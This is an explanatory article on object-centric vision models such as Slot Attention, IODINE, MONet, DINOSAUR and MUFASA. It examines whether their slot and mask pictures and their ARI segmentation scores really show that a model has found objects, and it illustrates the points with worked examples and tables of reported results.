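# Reading slot and mask pictures in object-centric models: do they show that a model has found objects?

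## What are slot and mask pictures, and what have they been taken to show?

Object-centric learning is a branch of machine learning that trains neural networks to describe an image as a small set of separate vectors, called slots, instead of the single undivided code that most networks produce. Ideally, each object in the scene gets its own slot. Many of these networks learn from images alone, without labels giving the outlines, names or number of objects. To show what a network has learned, researchers publish pictures of the part of the image that each slot covers and of what the network can rebuild from that slot alone. Much of the evidence offered that a model has "discovered objects" comes from these pictures, usually together with a segmentation score, which measures how well the model's division of the pixels matches a labelled one.

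*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) contains a typical slot and mask picture. Each row begins with an input image, for instance a computer-rendered scene with a few cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain background. Beside it are the network's reconstruction of the whole scene and a map that gives each slot its own colour. Then comes one panel per slot, with a border in the matching colour. One panel contains only the cylinder, another contains a cube, and a panel left over after all the objects have been shown contains only some background. It looks very much as if the network has separated the scene into its objects.

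### From an image to slots

The model behind the figure is an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder turns the image into a short code, here the set of slots, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both networks to bring the copy closer to the original, which Locatello and colleagues measure by the mean squared difference between pixels. In their experiments with rendered scenes, seven slots of 64 numbers each (448 in total) represent an image of 128 by 128 pixels in three colour channels (49,152 numbers).

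The encoder begins with a convolutional network that computes a feature vector for each location. Each vector is a list of numbers describing the colours and edges in a small neighbourhood. The encoder keeps the full resolution of the rendered scenes, so there are 16,384 vectors. It also adds an encoding of position to each vector, because the next step treats the vectors as an unordered set and would otherwise receive no direct information about where they came from.

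That next step is the Slot Attention module. Attention lets one set of vectors draw information from another. The network compares each vector in the first set (as a "query") with each vector in the second (as a "key"), turns the similarities into weights, and uses these weights to average the contents of the second set (the "values"). In Slot Attention, the slots supply the queries, and the image locations supply the keys and values.

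For every image, the module draws its initial slots at random from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread it learned in training. Since all slots come from the same distribution, none has a fixed role, and the slot that ends up with the cube on one run may end up with the sphere on the next. The experimenter chooses the number of slots and can change it after training. Locatello and colleagues trained with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects and tested with eleven on scenes of up to ten.

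Then the rounds of attention begin. Write $x_i$ for the feature vector at location $i$ and $s_j$ for slot $j$. The module computes a score for every pair,

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\; k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j),$$

where $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps into a common space of $D$ dimensions. A softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{il}}}.$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the $K$ slots, so the weights at each location add up to one, and a slot can gain weight there only if other slots lose it. The literature calls this constraint competition between slots, and the term means nothing more than that. Ordinary attention normalises over the inputs, so each slot's weights would add up to one across the image, and two slots could both have most of their weight on the cube. When Locatello and colleagues normalised over the inputs, performance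 fell significantly on both tasks they tested. The weights $a_{ij}$ of one slot, laid out as an image, form that slot's attention mask.

Next the module collects, for each slot, a weighted mean of what the locations have to offer:

$$u_j = \frac{\sum_i a_{ij}\, v(x_i)}{\sum_i a_{ij}},$$

with $v$ a third learned linear map. Dividing by the slot's total weight keeps the result on the same scale whether the slot has won a large region or a small one. Locatello and colleagues found that a mean trains more stably than a plain sum and gives significantly better scores.

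A gated recurrent unit then combines $u_j$ with the previous slot. This small network learns how much of the old state to keep and how much new input to let in. A second small network refines the result, and both networks use the same weights for every slot. The updated slots become the queries for the next round, for three rounds in all. In the printed attention masks, a slot still takes in parts of several objects after the first round, but by the second the slots have begun to specialise on single objects.

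Slot Attention is a soft version of the k-means algorithm with learned parts added. K-means places a few centres among a cloud of points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. When Locatello and colleagues removed the learned parts, the score on the rendered scenes fell from 98.8 to 75.5 out of 100. *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics* (Joy, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, where the average overlap with the labelled objects was 37.4 out of 100 with no learned components in the grouping step, against 38.3 for the full module. The two experiments used different features. Joy and colleagues took theirs from DINO, a vision network already trained on a large body of images, and kept it frozen, while Locatello and colleagues trained a small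 encoder from scratch. The datasets and scores differ too, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a simple grouping step is enough when the features already form clusters.

In either case the module groups locations by the similarity of their feature vectors. Locatello and colleagues write in their appendix that Slot Attention "does not know about objects per-se" and makes no distinction between clustering objects, colours or regions of space. They rely on the training task to push the slots towards objects.

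### From slots back to an image

Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019) designed the decoder in *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* for autoencoders with a single code vector, to help the vector represent an object's position separately from its other features. Decoders at the time produced an image from a vector through a series of upsampling layers. The filters in those layers are the same everywhere in the image and carry no information about where they are applied, so to draw a small disc at the top left, the network has to learn a complicated function that works inwards from the borders.

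The spatial broadcast decoder gets around this by copying the code vector to every position of a grid, appending each position's horizontal and vertical coordinates to its copy, and running an ordinary convolutional network over the grid. Every position then has the full description of the object and its own coordinates, so drawing becomes, as Watters and colleagues put it, little more than a thresholding operation, in which the network paints a position if its coordinates lie within the object and otherwise leaves it alone.

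Locatello and colleagues apply this kind of decoder to each slot separately, with the same weights for all slots. (For the rendered scenes they copy the slot onto a coarse grid of 8 by 8 and upsample from there, so their version is something of a hybrid.) For slot $k$ and pixel $p$ the decoder puts out four numbers, three for a colour $c_k(p)$ and one raw mask value $\alpha_k(p)$. A second softmax over slots turns the raw values into weights, and the final image is the weighted sum of the colours:

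$$m_k(p) = \frac{e^{\alpha_k(p)}}{\sum_l e^{\alpha_l(p)}}, \qquad \hat{x}(p) = \sum_k m_k(p)\, c_k(p).$$

The weights $m_k$ form the decoder mask of slot $k$, which many papers call an alpha mask. The decoder processes each slot independently until this softmax.

One model yields two sets of masks. The attention mask shows how strongly a slot drew on each location during encoding, and the decoder mask shows how much the slot contributes to each pixel of the reconstructed image. Both sum to one across slots and look like segmentations, and papers print either one. The panels with one object each are per-slot reconstructions. Some papers show the colours $c_k$ alone, and others first multiply them by the mask $m_k$, as Locatello and colleagues did for their main figure.

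### One pixel

Turning these weights into a coloured map loses information. If three slots have scores of 2, 1 and 0 for a pixel, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The softmax then gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about a third of the pixel's weight goes to slots other than the first.

To draw the map, most papers now keep only the slot with the highest weight. *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual operation, an argmax over slots, which assigns each patch of the image to that slot. A pixel with scores of 10, 1 and 0, where the first slot has 99.98 per cent of the weight, therefore appears in the first slot's colour at full strength. So does a pixel with scores of 0.1, 0 and 0, where the split is 36, 32 and 32 per cent, nearly a tie.

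Locatello and colleagues drew their combined map differently, by replacing each slot's reconstruction with a flat colour and using the masks to mix the colours just as they mix the image. With pure red, green and blue for the three slots, the example pixel would be a brownish red, with RGB values of roughly 170, 62 and 23 out of 255. A pixel whose weight is split between slots therefore appears as a mixed colour. Clean edges in a blended map are some evidence that the weights are close to all or nothing, whereas an argmax map has clean edges whatever the weights are.

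The individual panels have a related weakness. If 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 are decoder weights, the first slot's panel shows its colour at two thirds of full strength, and the second slot's panel contains a faint trace at about a quarter. Readers can easily miss this trace, but it is still added into the reconstruction.

Two more features of the softmax matter when reading a mask. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. A high weight therefore means that the slot matches the location better than the other slots do, but not necessarily that it matches well. The weights at each location must also add up to one, so every pixel is assigned to one or more slots, even if no slot fits it.

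In most of their runs, Locatello and colleagues found that the model spread a uniform background over all slots. With seven slots and an even split, each slot has a weight of 0.14 there, so an argmax picture would assign the background pixels based on differences too small to mean anything. The picture is tidier when the model gives the background its own slot, but in one experiment with eleven slots, only one of five runs did this. Locatello and colleagues printed the pictures from that run, and only for images where the model had successfully separated the objects. They disclose both choices in the caption and the text around it, but a reader who skips these would take the rare outcome for the normal one.

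### Where the figure comes from

The layout goes back to two papers that DeepMind researchers published early in 2019. In *MONet*, Burgess, Matthey and colleagues (2019) built a model that splits an image into components one at a time. An attention network proposes a mask for the first component. The model subtracts this mask from the "scope", the share of each pixel still unexplained, and the network proposes the next mask within what is left. If the first mask takes 0.9 of a pixel, the later ones have 0.1 to divide. The last slot receives the remainder, so the masks add up to one. A variational autoencoder, which is an autoencoder with a noisy code and a penalty on how much the code carries, then encodes each component and rebuilds it with a spatial broadcast decoder.

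The MONet figure shows the input, the summed reconstruction, a colour-coded segmentation and then the reconstructions of the seven slots, each shown side by side with and without its mask. A slot's reconstruction outside its mask doesn't affect the training loss, so the unmasked version can contain anything there. In scenes of a room with a few objects, the unmasked reconstructions of the floor and walls continued smoothly behind the objects that hid them. In scenes of flat coloured shapes on a plain background, the unmasked reconstruction of a shape was generally a uniform field of the shape's colour, so the outline of the heart or square in the masked version comes entirely from the mask.

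Burgess and colleagues concluded that the model decomposes scenes into "semantically meaningful components". The panels are the only evidence for this in the body of the paper. They also report that wall and sky shared one slot and that the masks of some objects included part of the shadow, but they do not treat this as an error. That seems reasonable for a first demonstration, though it shows how loosely the word "meaningful" can be applied.

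*Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference* (Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues, 2019) followed in March of the same year. It introduced IODINE, which processes all slots at once. The model starts with a guess for every slot, decodes the slots into colours and masks, and compares the result with the image. Over several iterations, it adjusts each slot based on what the others have failed to explain. The paper added coloured borders to the figure, and Locatello and colleagues later reused its plotting script. Greff and colleagues wrote that the model "can provide a readily interpretable segmentation", and they reported a number alongside the picture.

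IODINE and Slot Attention use nearly the same decoder but combine its output differently. IODINE treats the slots as a statistical mixture, so it compares each slot's colour with the pixel separately and uses the masks to weight these comparisons. Slot Attention first adds up the colours, weighted by the masks, and compares only the sum with the pixel. A red slot and a green slot with half the weight each could therefore reproduce a brownish pixel perfectly in Slot Attention, while IODINE would penalise both for not matching it. In principle, then, Slot Attention, the newer model, penalises slots less for sharing a pixel.

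Slot Attention improved on its predecessor, IODINE, mostly in speed. It fills the slots in a single encoding pass with three rounds of attention, whereas IODINE decodes, compares and encodes again in every iteration. On eight graphics processors of the same type, Slot Attention trained in about 24 hours and IODINE in roughly seven days.

The number beside the picture is the Adjusted Rand Index (ARI), which compares the model's grouping of the pixels with the labelled grouping, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The three papers' results on three synthetic datasets became the standard reference. CLEVR6 has rendered scenes with up to six solids, Multi-dSprites has flat coloured shapes that may overlap, and Tetrominoes has images of three Tetris-style blocks.

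| Model | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention (2020) | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| IODINE (2019) | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| MONet (2019) | 96.2 | 90.4 | no result |
| Plain network in place of Slot Attention | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

The scores are averages over five training runs, calculated on 320 images using only foreground pixels. The Slot Attention scores are based on the decoder masks, so they don't directly measure the attention masks. Greff and colleagues produced the scores for both MONet and IODINE, and Locatello and colleagues reused them. The Slot Attention score on Tetrominoes excludes one of the five runs, in which the model split the images into stripes.

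In the baseline in the last row of the table, an ordinary network computes the slots in a fixed order, while the per-slot decoder stays the same. The score drops by more than thirty points on every collection, so drawing each slot separately is not enough on its own to produce good masks. Slot Attention and IODINE tie on CLEVR6 and nearly tie on Tetrominoes, but Slot Attention scores clearly higher on Multi-dSprites.

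All of this concerns simple synthetic images, and Locatello and colleagues expected their model to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures, as IODINE had. Later models mostly reconstruct features instead of pixels. As Bock and colleagues recount, DINOSAUR brought slots to real photographs by training them to reconstruct the features of a pretrained vision network. A slot in such a model decodes into features, which can't be viewed directly, so the figure has to rely on the masks alone. The masks are also coarse. Joy and colleagues, for instance, divide each photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches.

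### What readers take from the picture

In their broader impact statement, Locatello and colleagues suggest using attention masks to check how slots have specialised, as well as for illustration. They note that the downstream task alone drives this specialisation, and that the masks show how the input features are distributed across the slots, which could help reveal whether the module has "specialized in unwanted ways". They add that more work is needed on whether attention weights help to explain the network's predictions, especially where the input features mean nothing to a human. They argue only that the weights may be a step towards more transparent predictions.

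Their example comes from a second model, which has no decoder and learns from labels to predict each object's shape, colour, size, material and position. Its masks are attention masks. The proposal is a sensible way to catch failures, since a mask that runs across two objects, or down one side of the image, shows that something has gone wrong. A mask that fits neatly over one object is harder to interpret, because the weight $a_{ij}$ determines how much of the vector $v(x_i)$ enters the slot, but not what that vector contains. In the encoder for the rendered scenes, four layers of 5-by-5 filters lie between the image and the features, so each feature vector can depend on a patch 17 pixels wide. A slot with all its weight inside the outline of a cube may still receive information about whatever is up to eight pixels outside it.

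Three claims, then, are easy to run together when looking at the figure:

- The mask covers an object.
- The slot holds the information about that object and about no other.
- The model groups the parts of an image as people do.

Anyone with a labelled outline of an object can check whether a mask covers it. The picture is direct evidence of this, although the colouring loses some information. The criterion for success is less definite than it looks. Biza, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) explain in *Invariant Slot Attention* that slots win the locations they can reconstruct, and that these "usually correspond to entire objects or coherent object parts". By that standard, a slot on the handle of a mug and a slot on the whole mug both count as success, but only the slot on the whole mug is suitable for counting mugs.

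The mask shows nothing of the slot's vector of 64 numbers, so it cannot show whether the slot holds information about that object and no other. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) make the same distinction in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. They treat forming entities from raw input, which they call segregation, and keeping information about different entities apart inside the network's representation as separate problems, each with its own difficulties.

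The IODINE paper states that the reconstructions show the slots to "contain all the information about the object". This is partly a reasonable inference. If the decoder can draw a small red cylinder in the right place from one slot alone, that slot must contain the cylinder's colour, shape and position, at least as far as they are visible. But it does not follow that the slot contains information about that object only. It could also contain traces of a neighbouring cube, and the picture would look the same if the decoder didn't use them when it draws the picture. Greff and colleagues later tested how readily a simple predictor can extract an object's properties from its slot, which is the kind of evidence the claim needs.

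Testing whether a model groups as people do requires comparing its groupings with people's across many images. The 2019 and 2020 papers contain no data from people, though they do refer to human perception. The IODINE abstract opens by stating that human perception is structured around objects, and the Slot Attention paper likens slots to "object files", a notion from the psychology of perception. But the labels that their models match closely come from the software that generated the scenes. A score of 98.8 on CLEVR6 means that the model recovered the solids that the program had placed on the floor. People would very probably divide such scenes in the same way, since the scenes offer hardly any alternative.

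A photograph can be divided into objects in many ways. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber hold that what counts as an object depends on context and task, and that the notion resists formal definition even for a tree, a hole or a river, which people pick out easily. A slot picture may show a tree in one colour, or its crown in one colour and its trunk in another. We can't tell which is closer to human perception without knowing how people would divide the same photograph, and for what purpose.

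## Do attention masks and decoder masks tell the same story?

Each slot has an attention mask and a decoder mask, which come from opposite ends of the network, but papers often refer to "the slot's mask" as though there were only one. In simple scenes both can look like a neat cut-out of an object, so readers can easily mistake one mask's score for the other's.

Locatello and colleagues score both kinds of mask, but not for the same model. The 98.8 on CLEVR6 is for the decoder masks of their autoencoder. The attention masks they score come from the property-prediction model, which has no decoder, and reach an ARI of 78.0 on CLEVR10, the full collection of scenes with up to ten objects. The gap of about twenty points can't be attributed to the type of mask alone, because the models differed in other ways that could explain part of it. The property-prediction model learned from labels instead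 of from reconstruction, was given more crowded scenes, and had an encoder that lowers the resolution, so Locatello and colleagues shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels for scoring. The 78.0 still shows that attention can separate objects fairly well in a network that never reconstructs them.

### How the masks can come apart

The training loss compares the copy with the original image and has no term that compares the two masks. The decoder receives only the slot vector and the coordinates, not the attention weights, so it has to compute anew which pixels the object covers.

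Consider a slot that attends to a plain red square covering 100 locations. If the slot puts equal weight on all 100, its update is the mean of their feature vectors. If it puts all its weight on the four central locations, its update is the mean of those four vectors. The two means will be close as long as the feature vectors are similar. Either way, the slot receives the colour red and a position at the centre of the square. It can also receive the square's size, because each feature vector depends on a neighbourhood and may encode the distance to the edges. The decoder could then draw the whole square even when the attention mask covers only the four central locations.

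The opposite mismatch is also possible. A slot may attend to a whole object, but the decoder may render it as a blob because the slot's vector is too short or the decoder is too weak to reproduce the outline.

### Sparse attention, whole objects

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs*, built a model that behaves much as in the dot thought experiment. They started by observing that Slot Attention normalises its weights twice, once across the slots and once across the image when it takes the weighted mean. These are the first steps of the Sinkhorn algorithm, which alternates the two normalisations until the totals in both directions match their required values. The algorithm comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from sources to destinations at the lowest cost.

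Their variant, SA-MESH, also makes the assignment sharper. It measures the entropy of the weights,

$$H(P) = -\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\log P_{ij},$$

which is lowest when every weight is close to 0 or 1, and takes a few steps of gradient descent on the matching costs to reduce it. Suppose two slots have become identical and there are two inputs to share. The usual normalisation gives each slot half of each input, so there are four weights of 0.5 and the entropy is about 1.39. SA-MESH adds a tiny amount of noise to break the tie, and the descent then moves towards one input per slot, where the entropy is zero. Zhang and colleagues wanted this because identical slots otherwise keep receiving the same information and can't separate two similar objects.

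One paper shows the attention maps of six slots for an image from Multi-dSprites, with the decoder masks below them. Each attention map is concentrated on a small region inside a shape, whereas ordinary Slot Attention usually covers the whole shape. The decoder masks show the complete shapes.

To score the decoder masks, Zhang and colleagues used mean intersection over union (mIoU) as well as ARI. They matched predicted masks to labelled objects one to one, divided the overlap of each pair by the area of their union, and averaged the results. Ordinary Slot Attention reached 24.3 out of 100 and SA-MESH 86.2. So the model whose attention maps look less like objects has decoder masks that fit the objects far better. It doesn't follow that sparse attention caused the improvement. A version that repeats the two normalisations without the sharpening step already reached 84.0. Ordinary Slot Attention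 also tends to spread the background over all its slots, which would drag its overlap down even where it separates the shapes well. (The ARI, calculated on the foreground alone, rose only from 92.2 to 95.6.)

Zhang and colleagues explain the mismatch as in the example of the square: the convolutional encoder carries information from an object's edge to its centre, so a slot only needs to draw on the centre. They infer this from the accuracy of the decoder masks and did not test it separately, but a result on another task is consistent with it. They trained models to predict the properties of the objects in CLEVR scenes, and counted a prediction as correct only if shape, material, colour and size were all right and the position was within 0.5 on axes running from −3 to 3. Average precision, a detection score out of 100, was 77.2 for Slot Attention and 98.9 for SA-MESH, so concentrating the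 weights evidently did not deprive the slots of information.

SA-MESH also changes what an attention map means, because the weights at a location no longer have to add up to one. The model learns how much total weight to give each location, and can give the background almost none. An argmax picture of these maps would still assign every pixel a slot's colour, including pixels that hardly contributed to any slot. Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether sparse attention is always desirable, and they tested only synthetic images.

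### Two masks from the same model

Work on photographs has added another kind of mask. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (Seitzer, Horn and colleagues, 2022), which introduced DINOSAUR, tried two decoders for reconstructing features. One is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small plain network that works much like a spatial broadcast decoder. It handles each slot separately and outputs a feature vector and a mask value for every patch, which gives an alpha mask. The other is a transformer, which generates the features patch by patch, with access to all the slots and to the features it has already generated. It doesn't output mask values, so Seitzer and colleagues used its attention weights instead, which show how much weight the decoder gave each slot while generating a patch.

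Papers call this a decoder mask too, but it has a weaker meaning. In an alpha mask, a weight of 0.8 means that the slot supplies four fifths of the mixture at that location. In a transformer decoder, the same weight means that the slot supplies most of what the decoder takes from the slots there, and the decoder may be filling in much of the patch from earlier patches anyway. In one configuration, with 784 patches per image, the DINOSAUR model used only one or two slots for the entire image, and its foreground ARI on COCO photographs was 13.1, compared with 35.8 when the same encoder was used with only 196 patches to generate. Seitzer and colleagues attribute the collapse to the decoder's capacity, which let it rebuild the features well with information from only a few slots.

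For the transformer decoder they also compared its masks with the attention masks of the Slot Attention module. Both sets come from the same trained models, so this is the direct comparison that the 2020 scores could not provide. The scores are averages over five training runs on COCO:

| Measure (out of 100) | Attention masks | Decoder masks |
|---|---|---|
| Images with at least one object correctly located | 66.0 | 67.2 |
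| Overlap with labelled object classes (mIoU) | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| Overlap with 171 classes, background included (mIoU) | 11.7 | 13.1 |

An object counts as correctly located if the tightest box around some mask overlaps the labelled box by at least half. The 1.2-point difference on this measure is smaller than the variation between runs, about 1.5 points. The differences in the other two rows are well above the variation, but for those scores the mask both supplies the outline and determines which features Seitzer and colleagues average to classify the region. Some of the advantage could therefore come from better class labels instead of better outlines.

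They concluded that decoder masks are consistently better and used them throughout. They also cite *Simple Unsupervised Object-Centric Learning for Complex and Naturalistic Videos* (Singh, Wu and Ahn, 2022), which had found alpha masks superior to attention masks. "Better" here means a closer fit to labelled regions. That is a good reason to choose decoder masks for segmenting photographs, but it isn't evidence that they describe the slots more faithfully.

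### How much of the score belongs to the decoder?

Bock and colleagues object to decoder masks on these grounds. Their MUFASA module runs Slot Attention on four layers of the pretrained network instead of one and fuses the results. They added it to DINOSAUR and to SPOT, a later model of the same general design. Then they compared versions using the transformer decoder with versions using the weaker MLP decoder to see how much each kind of mask deteriorated.

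The scores below are class-level mean best overlap on COCO. This measure takes each labelled class region in a photograph, such as all the people together, finds its overlap with the best-fitting mask, and averages these overlaps. Bock and colleagues report the MLP scores and the percentage drops, and the transformer scores can be calculated from these by division.

| Model | Attention masks, transformer to MLP | Decoder masks, transformer to MLP |
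|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 38.1 to 31.4 (−17.6%) | 39.7 to 30.5 (−23.2%) |
| DINOSAUR with MUFASA | 42.6 to 34.0 (−20.2%) | 43.0 to 31.0 (−27.9%) |
| SPOT | 43.1 to 32.3 (−25.1%) | 44.3 to 32.4 (−26.9%) |
| SPOT with MUFASA | 45.5 to 34.7 (−23.7%) | 42.9 to 32.0 (−25.4%) |

Decoder masks lose more than attention masks do in all four models. The ranking also flips for DINOSAUR, where decoder masks score higher with the transformer and lower with the MLP. Bock and colleagues conclude that decoder scores "do not reliably reflect the quality of the slot-object binding itself", meaning the link between a slot and its object.

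The table supports this only in part. The extra loss is clear for the two DINOSAUR models, at about six and eight percentage points, but it is under two points for both SPOT models. The attention masks also lose between 18 and 25 per cent. This is expected, because the slots are trained through the decoder, so a weaker decoder changes their training signal. A cleaner test would train several decoders on one frozen set of slots, so that any change in the decoder masks had to come from the decoder. Until someone runs that test, the safer conclusion is that both scores depend on the decoder, the decoder-mask score generally more so.

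The choice of mask can also decide which model scores higher. In their main results, Bock and colleagues follow earlier work and report whichever of the two masks scores higher. On COCO, SPOT with MUFASA scores 45.5 using attention masks, and SPOT alone scores 44.3 using decoder masks, a gain of 1.2 points. When both models are scored on the same type of mask, adding MUFASA raises the attention-mask score by 2.4 points and lowers the decoder-mask score by 1.4. Bock and colleagues disclose the rule, but their main table doesn't show which mask produced each number.

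In MUFASA, even the attention mask is a less direct record of how a slot was formed than it is in the original module. Four separate modules each produce a set of slots and masks. A small network fuses the slots, while a weighted sum fuses the masks, so the printed mask summarises the weights used to form the four slots that were fused into one. In the DINOSAUR version, the two middle layers count twice as much as the outer two because the sum runs over neighbouring pairs.

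### What the display adds and removes

An alpha mask need not mark out an object. *Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (Löwe, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a model may use the alpha mask to produce a grey value instead of to separate objects. Slot Attention's training loss allows this because it depends only on the mixed colour. If black is 0 and white is 1, a slot that paints white with a mask value of 0.6, mixed with one that paints black at 0.4, gives a grey of 0.6. A slot that paints that grey with a mask value of 1 gives the same pixel, but in the first case the mask sets the brightness. This need not happen on grey images. Locatello and colleagues trained a model on a greyscale version of CLEVR6, and its decoder masks reached an ARI of 98.5.

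If a paper multiplies each reconstruction by its mask, a reader can't spot the problem, because the white slot with a mask of 0.6 and the grey slot with a mask of 1 look identical. If it shows the reconstructions whole, one panel is white and the other grey. Locatello and colleagues multiplied by the mask in their main figure but showed whole reconstructions for the greyscale model. A whole reconstruction shows what the decoder produces from a slot before the slots compete for each pixel, while a multiplied one shows what the slot adds to the final image. Multiplication also turns the panel black outside the object, which makes any slot look tidy.

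Enlarging the masks has subtler effects on the borders between slots. Bock and colleagues stretch the coarse grid of attention weights to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values between neighbouring grid points, and then assign each pixel to the slot with the largest weight. Suppose two slots share an image, patch centres are 16 pixels apart, and one slot's weight is 0.9 at one centre and 0.3 at the next. The interpolated weight falls to 0.5 two thirds of the way across, so the border appears about 11 pixels from the first centre. Assigning whole patches first would put the border at 8 pixels, on the edge between the patches. The contours in such pictures are smooth partly because of the interpolation.

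Seitzer and colleagues also resize the masks before comparing them with the labels, so resizing affects the scores as well as the pictures. In the MUFASA experiments, a grid of 14 by 14 values is compared with labels at 320 by 320 pixels, so each value covers a block about 23 pixels wide. A thin chair leg may be missing from a mask because the grid is too coarse to show it, whatever the slot contains. Locatello and colleagues enlarged the printed 2020 attention masks to 128 by 128 pixels but calculated the ARI at 32 by 32. Bock and colleagues lay the coloured regions over the photograph, whose real edges show through and can make a rough mask seem to fit better than it does.

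Finally, someone chooses which images a paper shows. The main visual comparison in the MUFASA paper has nine, three from each collection, and the caption describes them as exemplary without explaining how they were chosen. The COCO test set alone contains 5,000 photographs. Nine pictures are enough to show what a good or bad mask looks like, but a reader needs the score or a random sample of images to judge how often each occurs.

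### Choosing the mask for the question

The alpha mask is the right one for cutting an object out of an image, or for predicting what will vanish from the reconstruction when a slot is deleted, because it gives the slot's share of each pixel. A transformer decoder has no such shares, and its attention weights only roughly indicate what deleting a slot would do.

The attention mask is the better guide to where a slot's information came from. If the slot for a cup has high attention weight on the hand holding it, features from the hand have entered the slot, even if the decoder mask covers only the cup. Low weight on the hand is weaker evidence that the slot contains no information about it, because features at the edge of the cup may already include some of the hand.

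It also matters which parts of the network remain in use. Locatello and colleagues point out that the slots can be used for other tasks without the decoder. A robot's planning system, for instance, might take the slot vectors directly and never produce an image. The decoder that makes the masks is then no longer running, so a high segmentation score for those masks is weak evidence of what the planner receives.

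## What does the ARI score measure, and when does it contradict the picture?

Papers that show a slot picture usually also report a segmentation score, most often the Adjusted Rand Index (ARI). Slot Attention's ARI on CLEVR6 was 98.8 out of 100. Because slots have no fixed roles, no particular slot is correct for a given pixel, so ARI compares pairs of pixels. Two pixels of the same cube should be in the same slot, no matter which one, while a pixel of the cube and a pixel of the sphere should be in different slots.

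### Counting pairs of pixels

William Rand proposed the Rand Index, on which ARI is based, in 1971 as a general way to compare two clusterings. Here, one clustering groups pixels by their object in the reference mask, and the other groups them by the slot with the largest weight at each pixel. $N$ pixels form $T = N(N-1)/2$ pairs. A pair agrees if both clusterings put its two pixels together or both put them apart, and the Rand Index is the share of pairs that agree.

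When an image has many objects, the Rand Index is high for almost any fine-grained grouping, because most pairs of pixels belong to different objects. Ten objects of 8 pixels each make 3,160 pairs, and only 280 of them lie within an object. A useless model that gave every pixel its own slot would correctly separate the other 2,880 pairs and get a Rand Index of 0.91.

Lawrence Hubert and Phipps Arabie worked out the usual correction for chance in 1985. Let $A$ be the number of pairs that share an object, $B$ the number that share a slot, and $S$ the number that share both. Now shuffle the slot labels among the pixels at random, keeping the size of each slot the same. Any given pair ends up in a common slot with probability $B/T$, so on average $AB/T$ of the pairs within objects do so by luck. The ARI is the amount by which $S$ exceeds this average, divided by the excess that a perfect match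 would have:

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - AB/T}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B) - AB/T}.$$

$S$ can't be greater than $A$ or $B$, so it reaches their average only when all three are equal. The two groupings are then identical, and the score is 1. Shuffled labels score 0 on average, and a grouping can score slightly below 0. Many papers multiply the score by 100.

Since the formula uses one slot per pixel, it ignores near-ties between slots, just as an argmax picture does.

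### Two objects of eight pixels

Suppose an image has two objects of 8 pixels each, and we leave the background out for now. Their 16 pixels form 120 pairs, and 28 pairs lie within each object, so $A$ is 56.

| Grouping | $B$ | $S$ | $AB/T$ | Rand Index | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each object in its own slot | 56 | 56 | 26.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One object halved between two slots | 40 | 40 | 18.7 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
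| Both objects in one slot | 120 | 56 | 56.0 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

For the halved object, the ARI is (40 − 18.67) / (48 − 18.67), or about 0.73. When both objects share one slot, shuffling the labels changes nothing, so the grouping is exactly as good as chance and scores 0.

The split lowers the ARI score much less than the merger does because it affects fewer pairs of pixels. Halving an object of 8 pixels separates 4 × 4 = 16 pairs that belong together, while merging two such objects joins 8 × 8 = 64 pairs that don't. The ratio is one to four for equal objects of any size.

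The ARI also depends heavily on object size. With one object of 100 pixels and another of 10, splitting the small object in half leaves the ARI at 0.99, but splitting the large one in half lowers it to 0.25, because the large object contains 4,950 pairs of pixels and the small one 45. *xMOD* (2025), a paper on finding objects in driving scenes, gives this bias towards large objects as a reason to add a score that counts objects instead of pixels.

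### What the foreground version leaves out

Most object-centric papers use foreground ARI (FG-ARI), which drops every pixel that the reference masks label as background before counting the pairs. *TSA* (2026), a paper on a slot model for video, gives the usual reason, which is that the score then reflects only how well the slots separate objects from one another. FG-ARI suits models like the original Slot Attention, which often spread a plain background over all their slots. Ordinary ARI would penalize them heavily for this, even if they separated the objects perfectly.

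Because FG-ARI excludes background pixels, a mask can extend any distance into the background without lowering the score. Suppose each of the two 8-pixel objects has its own slot, but each slot also covers 24 background pixels. FG-ARI is still 1, but the overlap between each mask and its object, measured as intersection over union (IoU), is only 8/32, or 0.25. This may be why ordinary Slot Attention had a high foreground ARI but a low overlap in Zhang and colleagues' results on Multi-dSprites.

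When an image contains only one labelled object, FG-ARI can only be 0 or 1, and a model that assigns the whole image to one slot always scores 1. For example, if the object has 16 pixels, all 120 pairs of pixels share an object. If one slot covers the whole image, all 120 pairs also share a slot, and the formula gives 0/0. By convention the score is then 1, because the two groupings of the foreground are identical. If two slots each take half of the object, $S$ and $AB/T$ are both 56 and the score is 0. The score is also 0 if one slot has 15 of the pixels and another has the remaining one.

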